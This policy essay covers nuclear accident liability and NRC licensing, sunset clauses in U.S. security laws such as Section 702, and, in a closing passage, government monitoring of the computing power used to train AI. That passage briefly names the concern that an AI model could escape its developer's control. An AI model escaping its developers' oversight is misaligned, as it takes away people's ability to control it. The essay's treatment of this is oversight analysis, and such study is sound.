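Companies also wanted protection from lawsuits after an accident. While Congress considered this, it asked the AEC how bad an accident could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared the AEC's report, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (1957), usually known as WASH-740. WASH-740 assumed a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, about 30 miles upwind of a major city, according to the antinuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor (2007). In the worst case, the reactor lost its cooling water, the emergency cooling and the containment building both failed, and half of the radioactive fission products escaped.

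In the worst case, a reactor accident could kill up to 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. Under the mildest assumptions, nobody outside the plant would die. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) polled experts, who put the chance of the worst case at around one in a million per reactor per year. But the AEC refused to treat this as a real estimate, and said that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude" of the probability, as Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

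An update in 1965 produced far worse results, mainly because reactors had become larger. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives figures of 45,000 deaths and $17 billion in damage. The AEC hoped that a low accident probability would make these numbers less alarming. According to Wellock, one contractor with very limited operating data put the chance of a major accident at no more than one in 500 per year of reactor operation, or up to two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. Another method gave between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's staff considered the estimates useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

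The keep-or-close test depends on p, the yearly chance of disaster, and uncertainty about p makes it nearly impossible to say how much safety is worth buying. If an accident would cost $7 billion, the expected loss per reactor is $7,000 a year at a probability of one in a million, but $14 million a year at one in 500. A safety system costing $1 million a year would be worth buying only in the second case. Companies could also choose the estimate that suited them. General Electric put the odds of a failure to shut down in an emergency at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, called this figure "nonsense"; his colleagues thought shutdown systems failed about once in 1,000 attempts.

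In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer, to better estimate the risk of a reactor accident using fault trees. These diagrams trace an accident back to the combinations of failed pumps, valves and power supplies that could cause it, so that analysts can calculate its probability from the failure rate of each part. The study was published in 1975, and critics found so many errors in it that the government partly withdrew its support in early 1979. That March, part of the core of the Three Mile Island 2 reactor in Pennsylvania melted. The study regained credibility because it had identified the kinds of weakness that led to the accident.

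### An insurance law meant to last ten years

In 1956 insurance companies formed pools that could offer about $60 million of coverage for each reactor. They had never offered any other industry more than $15 million, but $60 million was less than 1% of the damage in WASH-740's worst case. Several electric companies said they would not build reactors, or would not load fuel into them, without more protection.

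The Atomic Energy Commission's staff proposed that the government cover all damage above the private insurance, because any ceiling would be arbitrary. Senator Clinton Anderson, a former insurance executive, thought Congress would never approve an unlimited commitment. He proposed a limit of $500 million, which an aide had suggested because it was halfway between zero and $1 billion.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 adopted Anderson's limit. Private insurers and the government together would pay up to $560 million for an accident, and nobody could sue the reactor's owner or suppliers for more. The act covered reactors licensed during the next ten years, by which time its supporters expected private insurers to have enough experience to take over. Congress has extended it five times, apart from a short stopgap in 2003:

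| Law passed | New reactors eligible until | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 1967 | Limit of $560 million, with $500 million from the government |
| 1965 | 1977 | Government share to shrink as private coverage grows |
| 1975 | 1987 | Reactor owners begin to share the cost of any accident |
| 1988 | 2002 | Maximum share per reactor rises from $5 million to $63 million |
| 2005 | 2025 | Maximum share rises to $95.8 million, then with inflation |
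| 2024 | 2065 | Longest extension so far, at 40 years |

Reactor owners' promise to pay for one another's accidents, rather than private insurance, replaced most of the government's share of the coverage. Private insurers now provide $500 million per site, about a quarter less after inflation than the $60 million they offered in the 1950s.

The expiry dates put little pressure on Congress. The authority to cover new reactors lapsed in 1987 and again after 2002, as Brown (2021) lists in *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act*. Reactors that already had coverage kept it for as long as they ran, and no company was starting a new one, so the lapses did not show whether the industry could manage without the law. The 2005 law required a formal review, and the regulator's chairman, Christopher Hanson (2021), sent Congress a report that recommended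 only modest changes. Opponents wanted a broader debate, and Beyond Nuclear complained in *Price-Anderson Act renewal hidden from public* that the House passed the 40-year extension without a public hearing.

### How the insurance works today

The owner of a reactor site buys $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in all. A 5% surcharge, if needed, brings the maximum payout to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

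Suppose an accident caused $5 billion in damage. The site's insurers would pay the first $500 million, and reactor owners would owe the rest, about $47 million per reactor. Owners have to pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the money would take about two years. If the damage exceeded the maximum, Congress would decide whether to pay more and where to find the money.

Owners have never had to make these payments. Three Mile Island produced the most claims, and the insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. They had money available for evacuated families by the time the governor advised pregnant women and parents of young children to leave.

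Part of the 1957 arrangement still applies to reactors that generate less than 100 megawatts of electricity. They need at most $74 million of private insurance and do not contribute to the shared fund. The government pays for damage above their insurance, up to a total of $560 million. A plant with six 77-megawatt reactors would therefore need only one $74 million policy, although its total output would be 462 megawatts. Congress first offered government coverage to help an inexperienced industry, and the industry's newest companies could still benefit from it.

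### Subsidy or compensation scheme

Critics call the limit a subsidy because owners do not have to insure against the worst accidents. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. If a single reactor in the United States caused that much damage, the scheme would cover less than a fifth of it.

A rough calculation suggests that the subsidy is small. The uncovered loss would be about $74 billion. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and had two accidents on this scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, the expected uncovered loss is about $7.4 million per reactor each year, or less than a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour for a large plant. If American reactors are ten times safer than the world average has been, it is less than a hundredth of a cent. A larger accident would raise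 these figures, but the subsidy would have to be many times greater to determine whether a plant makes money.

Removing the liability limit might not help victims much. A company with $10 billion in assets would go bankrupt before it could pay $90 billion in damages. Under the Price-Anderson Act, other reactor owners have to contribute, and after a severe radioactive release the plant's owner gives up most legal defenses, so victims can receive compensation without proving negligence. The shared fund also gives every owner a reason to care how safely the others run their plants.

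The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Long-term Extension of Price-Anderson Needed to Advance Clean Energy Tech* makes the industry's main argument, that investors need to know how the law will treat liability. This is a good reason to give each reactor a long guarantee, but owners already had one. It is a weaker reason to leave the terms for new reactors in place until 2065, because Congress could have kept the guarantee and still reviewed the liability limit every ten years.

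### How licensing became entrenched

By the early 1970s even members of the AEC's friendly oversight committee in Congress wanted to break the agency up. Critics accused it of promoting nuclear power so eagerly that it silenced its own safety experts. In 1974 Congress gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and moved research and promotion to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. This removed an obvious conflict of interest, but it also meant the NRC would be blamed for an accident and get no credit for a power plant. Managers who decided how much to spend on Y2K repairs were in a similar position.

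Since the early 1990s, Congress has required the NRC to recover most of its budget from the companies it regulates. Shrinking the agency would therefore save taxpayers very little, so Congress has had less reason to ask whether each part of the work is necessary. Applicants pay a standard rate of about $300 for each hour that staff spend on a review. The NRC cannot expand simply by billing more hours, because Congress still sets its total budget. The fees are harder on new companies than on operating plants, because a new company may have to pay them for years before it sells any electricity.

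The staff's expertise also favored existing designs. Every licensed power reactor in the country uses ordinary water for cooling, and the NRC wrote its detailed rules for that type. In these reactors, a high-pressure pipe can burst and let the water boil away. A reactor cooled by liquid sodium runs at close to normal air pressure, but sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water. An applicant with this design had to seek exemptions from rules that did not fit and persuade the staff that it had dealt with hazards the rules did not cover.

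This made licensing slower and less predictable but did not prevent approval. By early March 2026, the NRC had issued construction permits under its old rules for four projects with unconventional cooling, including TerraPower's 345-megawatt sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026).

The NRC must show that any new safety requirement beyond "adequate protection" of the public is worth its cost. Old requirements did not regularly face the same test, so they tended to stay. But the industry sometimes exaggerates when it complains that the rules only get stricter. After Fukushima, the NRC decided against requiring filters on emergency vents, and in 2019 its commissioners dropped a proposal to require emergency equipment to withstand newly estimated floods and earthquakes.

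### How much regulation raised costs

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all ever built. It uses "overnight" cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built in one night, with no interest on loans. Among 48 American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident, the cost per kilowatt rose by 187% after inflation, or about 23% a year. In South Korea, costs fell by about half between 1971 and 2008.

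The American increase therefore began before the accident that many people blame for it. Regulation could still have contributed, because the rules were already changing. The AEC's draft list of general design criteria grew from about two dozen in 1965 to 70 in 1967, and in 1971 a court ordered the agency to review environmental hazards more broadly. South Korea's experience shows that costs do not have to rise, but South Korea also built similar plants one after another with experienced crews. The study did not try to separate these causes.

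Koomey, Hultman and Grubler replied in 2017 that the study included misleading data on early experimental plants and hid the true cost by leaving out interest. Slower construction adds more interest. If a company spends $5 billion in equal year-end payments and borrows at 8%, a five-year project costs about $5.9 billion by completion, and a ten-year project about $7.2 billion. Counting interest makes nuclear power look more expensive, but it can also make regulation look worse, because overnight cost leaves out the interest added by regulatory delays.

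*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) divides the cost of American plants into items and calculates how much each contributed to the rise between 1976 and 1987. More than half of the rise came from "soft" costs such as engineering and the supervision of workers, not from the reactor hardware. The paper also models the containment building, whose cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and finds that safety rules explain only part of the increase. In recent plants, workers' productivity was as little as one-thirteenth of what the industry had expected. Later plants of a standard design also cost more than the first, although costs usually fall when companies repeat a job.

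These results rule out the industry's simplest complaint, that stricter safety standards explain nearly all of the cost increase. Regulation could still have been a major cause, because some of the extra supervisors and engineers were there to produce documents that regulators demanded, and time that crews spend waiting for inspections shows up as low productivity. Regulation clearly raised costs, but nobody has a reliable estimate of its share of the increase.

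Market conditions also affected how many plants companies built. By late 2008, when natural gas was expensive and limits on carbon dioxide seemed likely, companies had announced up to 30 new American reactors. Gas prices then fell, and companies put most of the plans on hold. Only two of these reactors, both in Georgia, have since opened. The licensing system had changed little since the announcements, so it cannot by itself explain why companies gave up.

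### The push for faster licensing

The ADVANCE Act passed with support from both parties, and President Biden signed it in July 2024. It required the NRC to add efficiency to its mission statement and make its reviews more predictable. It also cut fees for some applicants, including the hourly rate for advanced reactors. In May 2025, President Trump went further with Executive Order 14300, which ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

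By early December 2026 the NRC had issued several important rules:

- In March it completed a licensing system for reactors of any design, which Congress had called for in 2019. Companies can still use the older procedures.
- In October it allowed applicants to use test data from reactors that DOE or the military had already demonstrated. This was the first major change to reactor rules completed under the order, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).
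- It also set schedules for contested hearings, which had often taken years. Most should now take about a year and the simplest about six months, partly because they will start while the staff are still reviewing the application, as Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) explains.
- In November it announced a rule that directs the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards toward new designs and important safety questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The public can comment until December 17, and the NRC would normally withdraw a rule of this kind if it received serious objections.

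In the investment newsletter *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, Gayed (2026) calculates that the November rule would end mandatory committee reviews for 85 license renewals. The committee's time is probably better spent on designs nobody has run before, although old plants also raise questions about how metal and concrete age.

Larger changes were still proposals when the NRC announced the October rule on test data. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes one of them, a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing.

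Supporters in Congress say the NRC is removing unnecessary obstacles, as the ADVANCE Act intended. Critics worry more about its independence. The administration fired Hanson, by then a Democratic commissioner, in June 2025 without giving a cause, and now requires the White House budget office to approve the NRC's rules. At a House hearing in January 2026, critics also alleged that DOE was improperly influencing the agency. Congress created the NRC to keep safety decisions away from officials whose job was to promote nuclear power.

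### Fitting the rules to the danger

Some of the old rules fit new reactors badly. Plans for evacuation and other protective measures must cover about ten miles around a conventional plant. Kairos is building a test reactor in Tennessee that is planned to produce 35 megawatts of heat, 7% of the output that WASH-740 assumed. A smaller reactor generally holds less radioactive material, so an accident would probably threaten a smaller area. Since 2023, the NRC has let companies with new designs calculate the size of this planning zone from how much material could escape and how likely that is. The zone might then end at the plant's fence. Critics reply that nobody has much experience with these designs, so the calculated probabilities may be wrong, as many were in the 1960s.

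Another dispute is about radiation doses below the legal limits, which plants must keep "as low as reasonably achievable". In July 2026 the NRC proposed replacing this requirement with specific limits. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the industry, opposes the change because it would let plants save money by exposing people to more radiation. A published price per unit of dose would prevent wasteful spending without giving up inexpensive precautions. Suppose 1,000 workers would each receive one extra millisievert, about four months' worth of natural radiation. On the usual assumption that cancer risk is proportional to dose, this would cause about 0.05 deaths. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding the dose is worth up to $500,000. A plant should therefore avoid it if that costs $50,000, even if the workers are within the limits, but not if it costs $5 million.

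Major accidents are too rare for the accident record to show soon enough whether the NRC has loosened its rules too far. Suppose the changes raised the chance of a major accident from one in a million to one in 100,000 per reactor per year. With 94 reactors, the chance of having no such accident in the next twenty years would still be 98%. The NRC would have to look for signs of the increased risk in near misses, equipment failures and inspection results, and it would need reviewers who could report bad news without losing their jobs.

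## Laws written to expire

Congress put an expiry date on the liability limits for nuclear accidents in 1957 and has repeatedly extended it. Legislators often use sunset clauses like this when they don't know how long a danger will last. Congress created the Federal Energy Administration in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo, and set it to end on June 30, 1976, but later extended it to the end of 1977. After September 11, 2001, Congress put expiry dates on several counterterrorism laws, and those laws have since had very different histories.

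### How an expiry date shifts bargaining power

A permanent law normally stays in force until the House, the Senate and the president agree to repeal it, while a temporary law ends unless they agree to renew it. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, explains that this default is the only formal difference between them, but it matters a great deal because passing any law is hard. A single chamber can therefore preserve a permanent program or end a temporary one by doing nothing. Elbridge Gerry warned in the First Congress that without an expiry date, the president or a single house could block a law's repeal.

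As a law's expiration date approaches, the legislators who would least mind a lapse gain bargaining power. Legislators can withhold their votes until they get changes to the program or something unrelated. In earlier years, opponents have little reason to seek repeal because they can wait for the program to come up for renewal.

Gersen thinks temporary laws suit newly recognized risks. Legislators who act soon after a scare know little and may be badly frightened, and a second vote lets them use what they have learned since. If the first decision was probably right, though, the second vote mainly adds work and another chance of error.

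An expiry date also encourages lobbying. Suppose a program is worth $10 million a year to a company that values each year's benefit 5% less than the previous year's. A permanent law is worth $200 million to the company, and a three-year law with no hope of renewal is worth about $29 million. If each renewal has a 90% chance of passing, the law is worth about $125 million, and the company could lose all of that every three years. The company therefore has good reason to spend heavily before each vote, which gives legislators who benefit from the spending a reason to keep the term short.

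Sunset clauses are easy to confuse with two other devices:

| Device | If nobody acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The power ends | Surveillance under FISA Section 702 |
| Mandatory review | The power continues | Telecommunications rules that regulators must review every two years |
| Lapse without new findings | The power ends | The yearly court approval that Section 702 surveillance also needs |

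A mandatory review cannot cause a law to lapse by accident, but legislators can ignore the report. Requiring new findings for renewal works well if the person who makes them is independent. If that person is an official who wants to keep the power, renewal may take only a signature, as it did when the health secretary extended COVID-19 liability protection to 2029.

### Chemical plants without inspectors

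The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) were meant to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or attacking the plants that held them. From 2007, companies with large enough amounts of certain chemicals had to report them to the federal government. Officials decided which sites were high-risk, and the companies running those sites had to write security plans and admit inspectors. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later took over the program.

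In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) program. Supporters in the Senate tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can stop. Rand Paul objected, questioning whether the program duplicated others. The Senate had not passed a renewal when the program's authority expired on July 27 (Industrial Cyber, *CISA, DHS urge Congress to reauthorize CFATS program*, 2023), though neither chamber had voted to end it.

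When the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) expired in 2023, about 3,300 facilities were no longer subject to them, according to a CISA notice quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Expiration Notice* (2023). CISA could no longer require companies to report chemicals or carry out their security plans, according to its *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Authorization Inspections Fact Sheet*. It also could no longer conduct about 160 inspections a month or check about 9,000 names a month for terrorist ties, as Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Lapse Impacts* (2023) relays.

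Over a year, that comes to some 1,900 missed inspections and 108,000 unvetted names. More than a third of inspections had found a security gap, according to Chemistry World's *Six month gap in vetting people with access to high-risk chemicals* (2024). If that rate had continued, the missed inspections would have found more than 600 gaps in the first year. Nobody knows how many of those gaps a terrorist would have used, and many plants probably kept their fences and guards. CISA still offered voluntary help, but the careless companies that most need inspecting are the least likely to ask for it.

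Industry leaders wanted the program back. Companies that have already paid for security don't want competitors to save money by neglecting it, and they may fear that states will write conflicting rules. Support from regulated companies normally entrenches a program, but here it wasn't enough to overcome one objection when the legislative calendar was crowded.

The deadline did not make Congress properly review the program. Legislators knew what inspectors had been finding but had no good estimate of how much the program reduced the risk of an attack. Paul's question about duplication deserved an answer, and Congress could have looked for one while the inspections continued. Instead, the program ended because the deadline passed. CISA later moved its fact sheets on the program to an archive of outdated material.

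### Terrorism insurance since 2002

After insurers lost more than $30 billion in the September 11 attacks, many stopped covering terrorism, and builders had trouble borrowing money for large projects. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of November 2002 required insurers to offer the coverage and committed the government to sharing very large losses. It was set to expire at the end of 2005, by which time private insurers were supposed to have adapted.

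Under the current terms, the government pays nothing unless an attack causes more than $200 million in insured losses. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines of business. The government then pays 80% of the rest, and combined payments by insurers and the government are capped at $100 billion a year. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $700 million in losses would pay its $200 million deductible and $100 million of the remainder, and the government would pay the other $400 million. The Treasury can recover some or all of its payments through a surcharge on policyholders.

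Congress has extended the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 four times, in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019, most recently to the end of 2027. The act required the Treasury to report on the program by mid-2005, before the program's first expiry date. The Treasury concluded that the program had achieved its temporary purpose and that extending it unchanged would hinder the private market. Congress extended it anyway but made insurers carry more of the risk. Over the years, it cut the government's share of losses above the deductible from 90% to 80% and raised the minimum losses for an attack to be covered from $5 million to $200 million.

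These were useful changes, and Congress might not have made them without a deadline. But none of the renewals depended much on evidence about the threat. No attack has met the law's conditions, so the government has never paid a claim and legislators had few results to judge. Their main evidence was about what insurers would charge or refuse to cover if the government withdrew. Insurers reasonably say they can't price a deliberate attack the way they price a hurricane. But they also pay nothing in advance for the government's promise, so they would probably want it even if they could price attacks.

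The terrorism insurance program lapsed once, for twelve days around New Year 2015, because Senator Tom Coburn blocked the bill to renew it over an attached provision on licensing insurance agents, which had nothing to do with terrorism. Lenders and insurers had anticipated the deadline, and many had written contracts that allowed for a lapse. The gap did little visible harm.

### Phone records and Section 215

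Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001 let the FBI ask a secret court to order the release of business records in terrorism and spying investigations. Congress first set the power to expire at the end of 2005. After short extensions, Congress renewed it in March 2006 and added privacy protections. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Vermeule on Emergency Lawmaking* cites these protections as an example of how legislators moderate emergency laws once the fear of overreach grows.

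Two months later, the secret court allowed the National Security Agency (NSA) to use Section 215 to collect records of nearly all phone calls in the United States. The records included numbers, times and durations, but not what people said. Congress renewed the power in 2010 and 2011, while the public and many legislators did not know how the government was using it. A deadline can't ensure a serious review if legislators don't know what they are renewing.

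Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked a copy of one of the court orders in 2013. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to classified files, reported on the program. It had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorized bulk collection.

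The power was due to expire on June 1, 2015, and lapsed for a day before Congress passed the USA Freedom Act. The act left the records with phone companies and required the government to request those linked to particular numbers or other specific terms. In this case the result did follow the evidence, which came from the leak, the board and the judges. The deadline gave reformers the leverage to use that evidence, because without it supporters of bulk collection could have blocked the bill and kept the program.

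The replacement program was no more successful. The NSA shut it down in early 2019 after technical problems, and in February 2020 the board reported that it had cost about $100 million over four years and had only twice produced information the FBI did not already have. This was a strong case for ending the phone program, which had already stopped. But Section 215 also covered ordinary requests for a suspect's hotel or financial records, which had not failed in the same way.

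Both chambers voted to extend the wider power in 2020, but they passed different versions. President Trump, angry about the surveillance of a former adviser to his 2016 campaign, threatened a veto, and the chambers never agreed on a final bill. Section 215 expired on March 15, 2020, except for investigations already under way and earlier offenses. Congress let a useless program and a possibly useful one end together, without deciding whether it still needed the second.

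### Section 702 and the 2026 deadline

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), passed in 2008, lets intelligence agencies require American phone and internet companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. A court approves the general procedures for up to a year at a time instead of approving each target. The agencies had 349,823 targets in 2025. When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect those messages too, and the FBI can search for them without a warrant. Congress has argued at each renewal about whether to require a warrant.

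In 2024 it renewed the power for only two years, to April 20, 2026. The renewal then went badly:

- In April, Republican defections defeated five-year and 18-month extensions. Congress moved the deadline by ten days.
- On April 29 the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. It had attached a ban on a government digital currency, which doomed the bill in the Senate, as Michigan Public's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reports.
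- On April 30 Congress extended the power again, to June 12.
- On June 5 a procedural vote in the Senate failed, with seven Republicans joining Democrats.
- On June 11 the House rejected another short extension by 198 votes to 218, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026).

Section 702 expired the next day, only partly because of privacy concerns. Democrats who normally supported the program voted no because Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, as acting director of national intelligence. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blames Trump's attempt to tie the renewal to a voting bill that could not pass.

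The surveillance continued because the court had approved a year of it in March, and the law keeps existing orders in force until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. Collection can therefore go on until March 17, 2027. The clause that keeps the orders in force also preserves companies' protection from lawsuits, which Rick Crawford, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, worried they would lose. In 2008 the surveillance court upheld similar wording in an earlier law.

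After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target was a foreign power or its agent. Keeping every target from 2025 would require about 960 applications a day, and many would fail. The real deadline is therefore in March. The continuation clause prevented a sudden gap in intelligence but removed most of the pressure to compromise in June.

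Members of both parties want to renew Section 702 before the new Congress meets in January, possibly by adding it to the annual defense bill. The question was still open on November 18, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Each side's view of when to vote depends on who will be voting. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants to act early because he expects "a very different 702" if the next Congress writes it (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Senator Ron Wyden, who wants a warrant rule, said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

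The repeated deadlines have brought some scrutiny. When Congress renewed the law in 2024, it added the FBI's internal approval rules for searches to the statute. The FBI's count of searches for Americans' messages fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Goitein (2026), who favors a warrant rule, told Congress that the FBI had not tracked all its searches, so the true number could be much higher.

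Legislators had weaker evidence about how much the program helps. The government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. That suggests the program is useful but doesn't show how much the agencies could have learned without it or how much a warrant rule would hinder them. The House Intelligence Committee (2023) quoted officials' assurances that the program saves lives, but outsiders can't check most of these claims because the cases are secret.

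Six days before the power expired, two Republican committee chairmen asked the administration which targets it might lose and how else it could collect the same intelligence. Congress should have had those answers long before the vote. The foreign threat had not changed between April and June, and the lapse resulted mostly from the legislative calendar and quarrels over other matters.

### What state reviews achieved

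American states have tried sunset clauses on a much larger scale. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about half the states followed, according to Gersen. The citizens' lobby Common Cause promoted the idea as a way to close unneeded agencies. A typical law set an end date for an agency, and a legislative committee reviewed the agency beforehand and recommended whether to keep it.

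Enthusiasm faded within a few years. The reviews took a lot of time for agencies to prepare for and for committees to conduct. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi concluded in 1982 that sunset laws had abolished only trivial regulations, which legislators would probably have repealed anyway. A more favorable 1984 study of Tennessee by Lyons and Freeman found that the laws led legislators to review agencies more often. Both could be right, since a review can improve an agency without closing it.

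The number of closures is weak evidence of whether the laws worked, because agencies also close without them. Most of the federal agencies in Lewis's count ended, although Congress never passed a general sunset law. A fair test would require comparing similar agencies with and without expiry dates and judging whether the closures were wise. States did not assign the dates at random, and they often began with small licensing boards, which are easier to close than a prison system or a highway department. The state record is therefore poor evidence of how a sunset clause would work for a program that guards against a rare catastrophe.

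Texas has kept its sunset system since 1977. A commission of ten legislators and two members of the public, with its own staff, reviews most agencies about every twelve years on a staggered schedule. The legislature has closed or merged dozens of agencies after these reviews, but it renews most, usually with changes.

### Reducing the faults

Kysar (2011) opposes sunset clauses and denies that they tend to give legislators better information or more flexibility. The four antiterrorism laws partly support her. The most useful evidence came from a Treasury report, an independent board, a court and a leak, not from a deadline alone. But the deadlines helped reformers in 2015 and made insurers accept more risk, so her objection is stronger against deadlines without reviews than against deadlines in general.

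Temporary rules also cost money when people have to adjust to them more than once, which Ginsburg et al. call "duplicative switching costs". A chemical company may put off buying a security system if the requirement could disappear in a year. Short terms make accidental lapses more likely as well. If each renewal independently has a 90% chance of passing, a program with three-year terms has a 39% chance of lasting 30 years without a break, because it needs nine renewals. With ten-year terms it needs two, and the chance is 81%.

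Better defaults can reduce this risk. A law could guarantee a vote, so that one senator could not end a program by objecting to a fast procedure. Under a similar bill that Senator Edward Kennedy proposed in 1979, the president would have sent Congress recommendations on groups of related agencies. If committees did not act within a year, the recommendations would have gone automatically to a vote in each chamber. *Dynamic Legislation* (Kysar 2019) examines other procedures that make it easier to change a law, including ones that avoid the filibuster, the Senate practice that lets a minority block most bills.

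Legislators can also choose what happens if they fail to act before a law expires. They could keep a program's basic duties in force while its more intrusive powers lapse. For CFATS, this might have meant continuing name checks and inspections for a year without adding new requirements. The fallback should still give the program's supporters less than they want, since otherwise they have little reason to negotiate, as happened with Section 702 in June 2026.

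If the powers in Section 215 had expired on separate dates, Congress could have let the phone program expire and still voted on ordinary records requests. Kennedy's bill also scheduled its reviews over different years so that committees would not face them all at once. But too many expiration dates can wear legislators out and give lobbyists more opportunities. Adler and Walker (2020) nevertheless argue that Congress should regularly reauthorize the laws under which agencies act, because old grants of power may no longer fit current problems.

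An independent review would do the most to make a deadline worthwhile, provided the reviewers can see secret or commercial data and report well before the vote. Their independence also needs protection. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the board that had exposed the weakness of the phone program, leaving the board without a quorum fifteen months before Section 702 was due to expire.

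## Monitoring the computing power used for AI

Besides intercepting messages, governments have begun to monitor the computing power, or compute, that companies use to train and run AI models. They worry that a future model could help someone build a biological weapon or could escape its developer's control, and the most capable models have usually needed the most compute. But most of the chip monitoring in force in late 2026 is meant to keep advanced American chips away from China.

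### Why governments watch compute

Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but a large training run needs thousands of specialized chips in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Ansari (2026) adds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that governments can deny chips to particular buyers and count the arithmetic operations a run requires. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, made over 90% of the world's advanced chips as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

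Several American laws and bills apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 100 trillion trillion. In practice, Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days, so a developer who wants to finish in 90 days needs about 32,000 chips. Few organizations have that many chips, and they are hard to hide.

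### Reports and customer checks

The simplest kind of monitoring relies on developers to report when a model crosses a threshold. The EU and California have laws of this kind in force. Ansari found that the EU, Britain and the United States had all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical way to check them.

Cloud companies could provide a check, since their billing records already show how many chips a customer rented, for how long and how the chips were connected. Each company's records cover only its own machines, so they would miss a developer that owns its data center and show only part of a training run split between two clouds. Electricity meters can reveal a large data center, but not whether it is training AI or running climate simulations.

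Software can also estimate from power use and network traffic whether a job is AI training. In tests with cooperative customers, it was right 95% of the time. If one job in 1,000 is a large training run, and the software misclassifies 5% of those runs and 5% of other jobs, only about one flagged job in 54 would be a large training run. BioWatch's alarms had the same problem. A cloud company could avoid most false alarms by looking only at customers that rent thousands of chips for weeks. But nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who are trying to disguise their work.

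Banks must verify their customers' identities, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 applied the same idea to foreign customers of American cloud companies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and a narrower rule took effect on November 19, 2026. The Commerce Department bureau that licenses exports wrote that this rule should stop Chinese companies and others from avoiding chip restrictions by renting computers in third countries (BIS 2026).

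Under the new rule, an exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's theoretical speed. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed above, that many chips could perform about 10²⁵ operations in a year, the EU's threshold for the most heavily regulated models. The rule counts linked data centers together, but a customer might still rent a little less than the limit from each of several unrelated companies.

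### Finding the chips

A proposed chip registry would record each advanced chip's owner and intended location, so that officials could compare the record with the chip's actual location. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends combining a registry with a location check based on signal delay.

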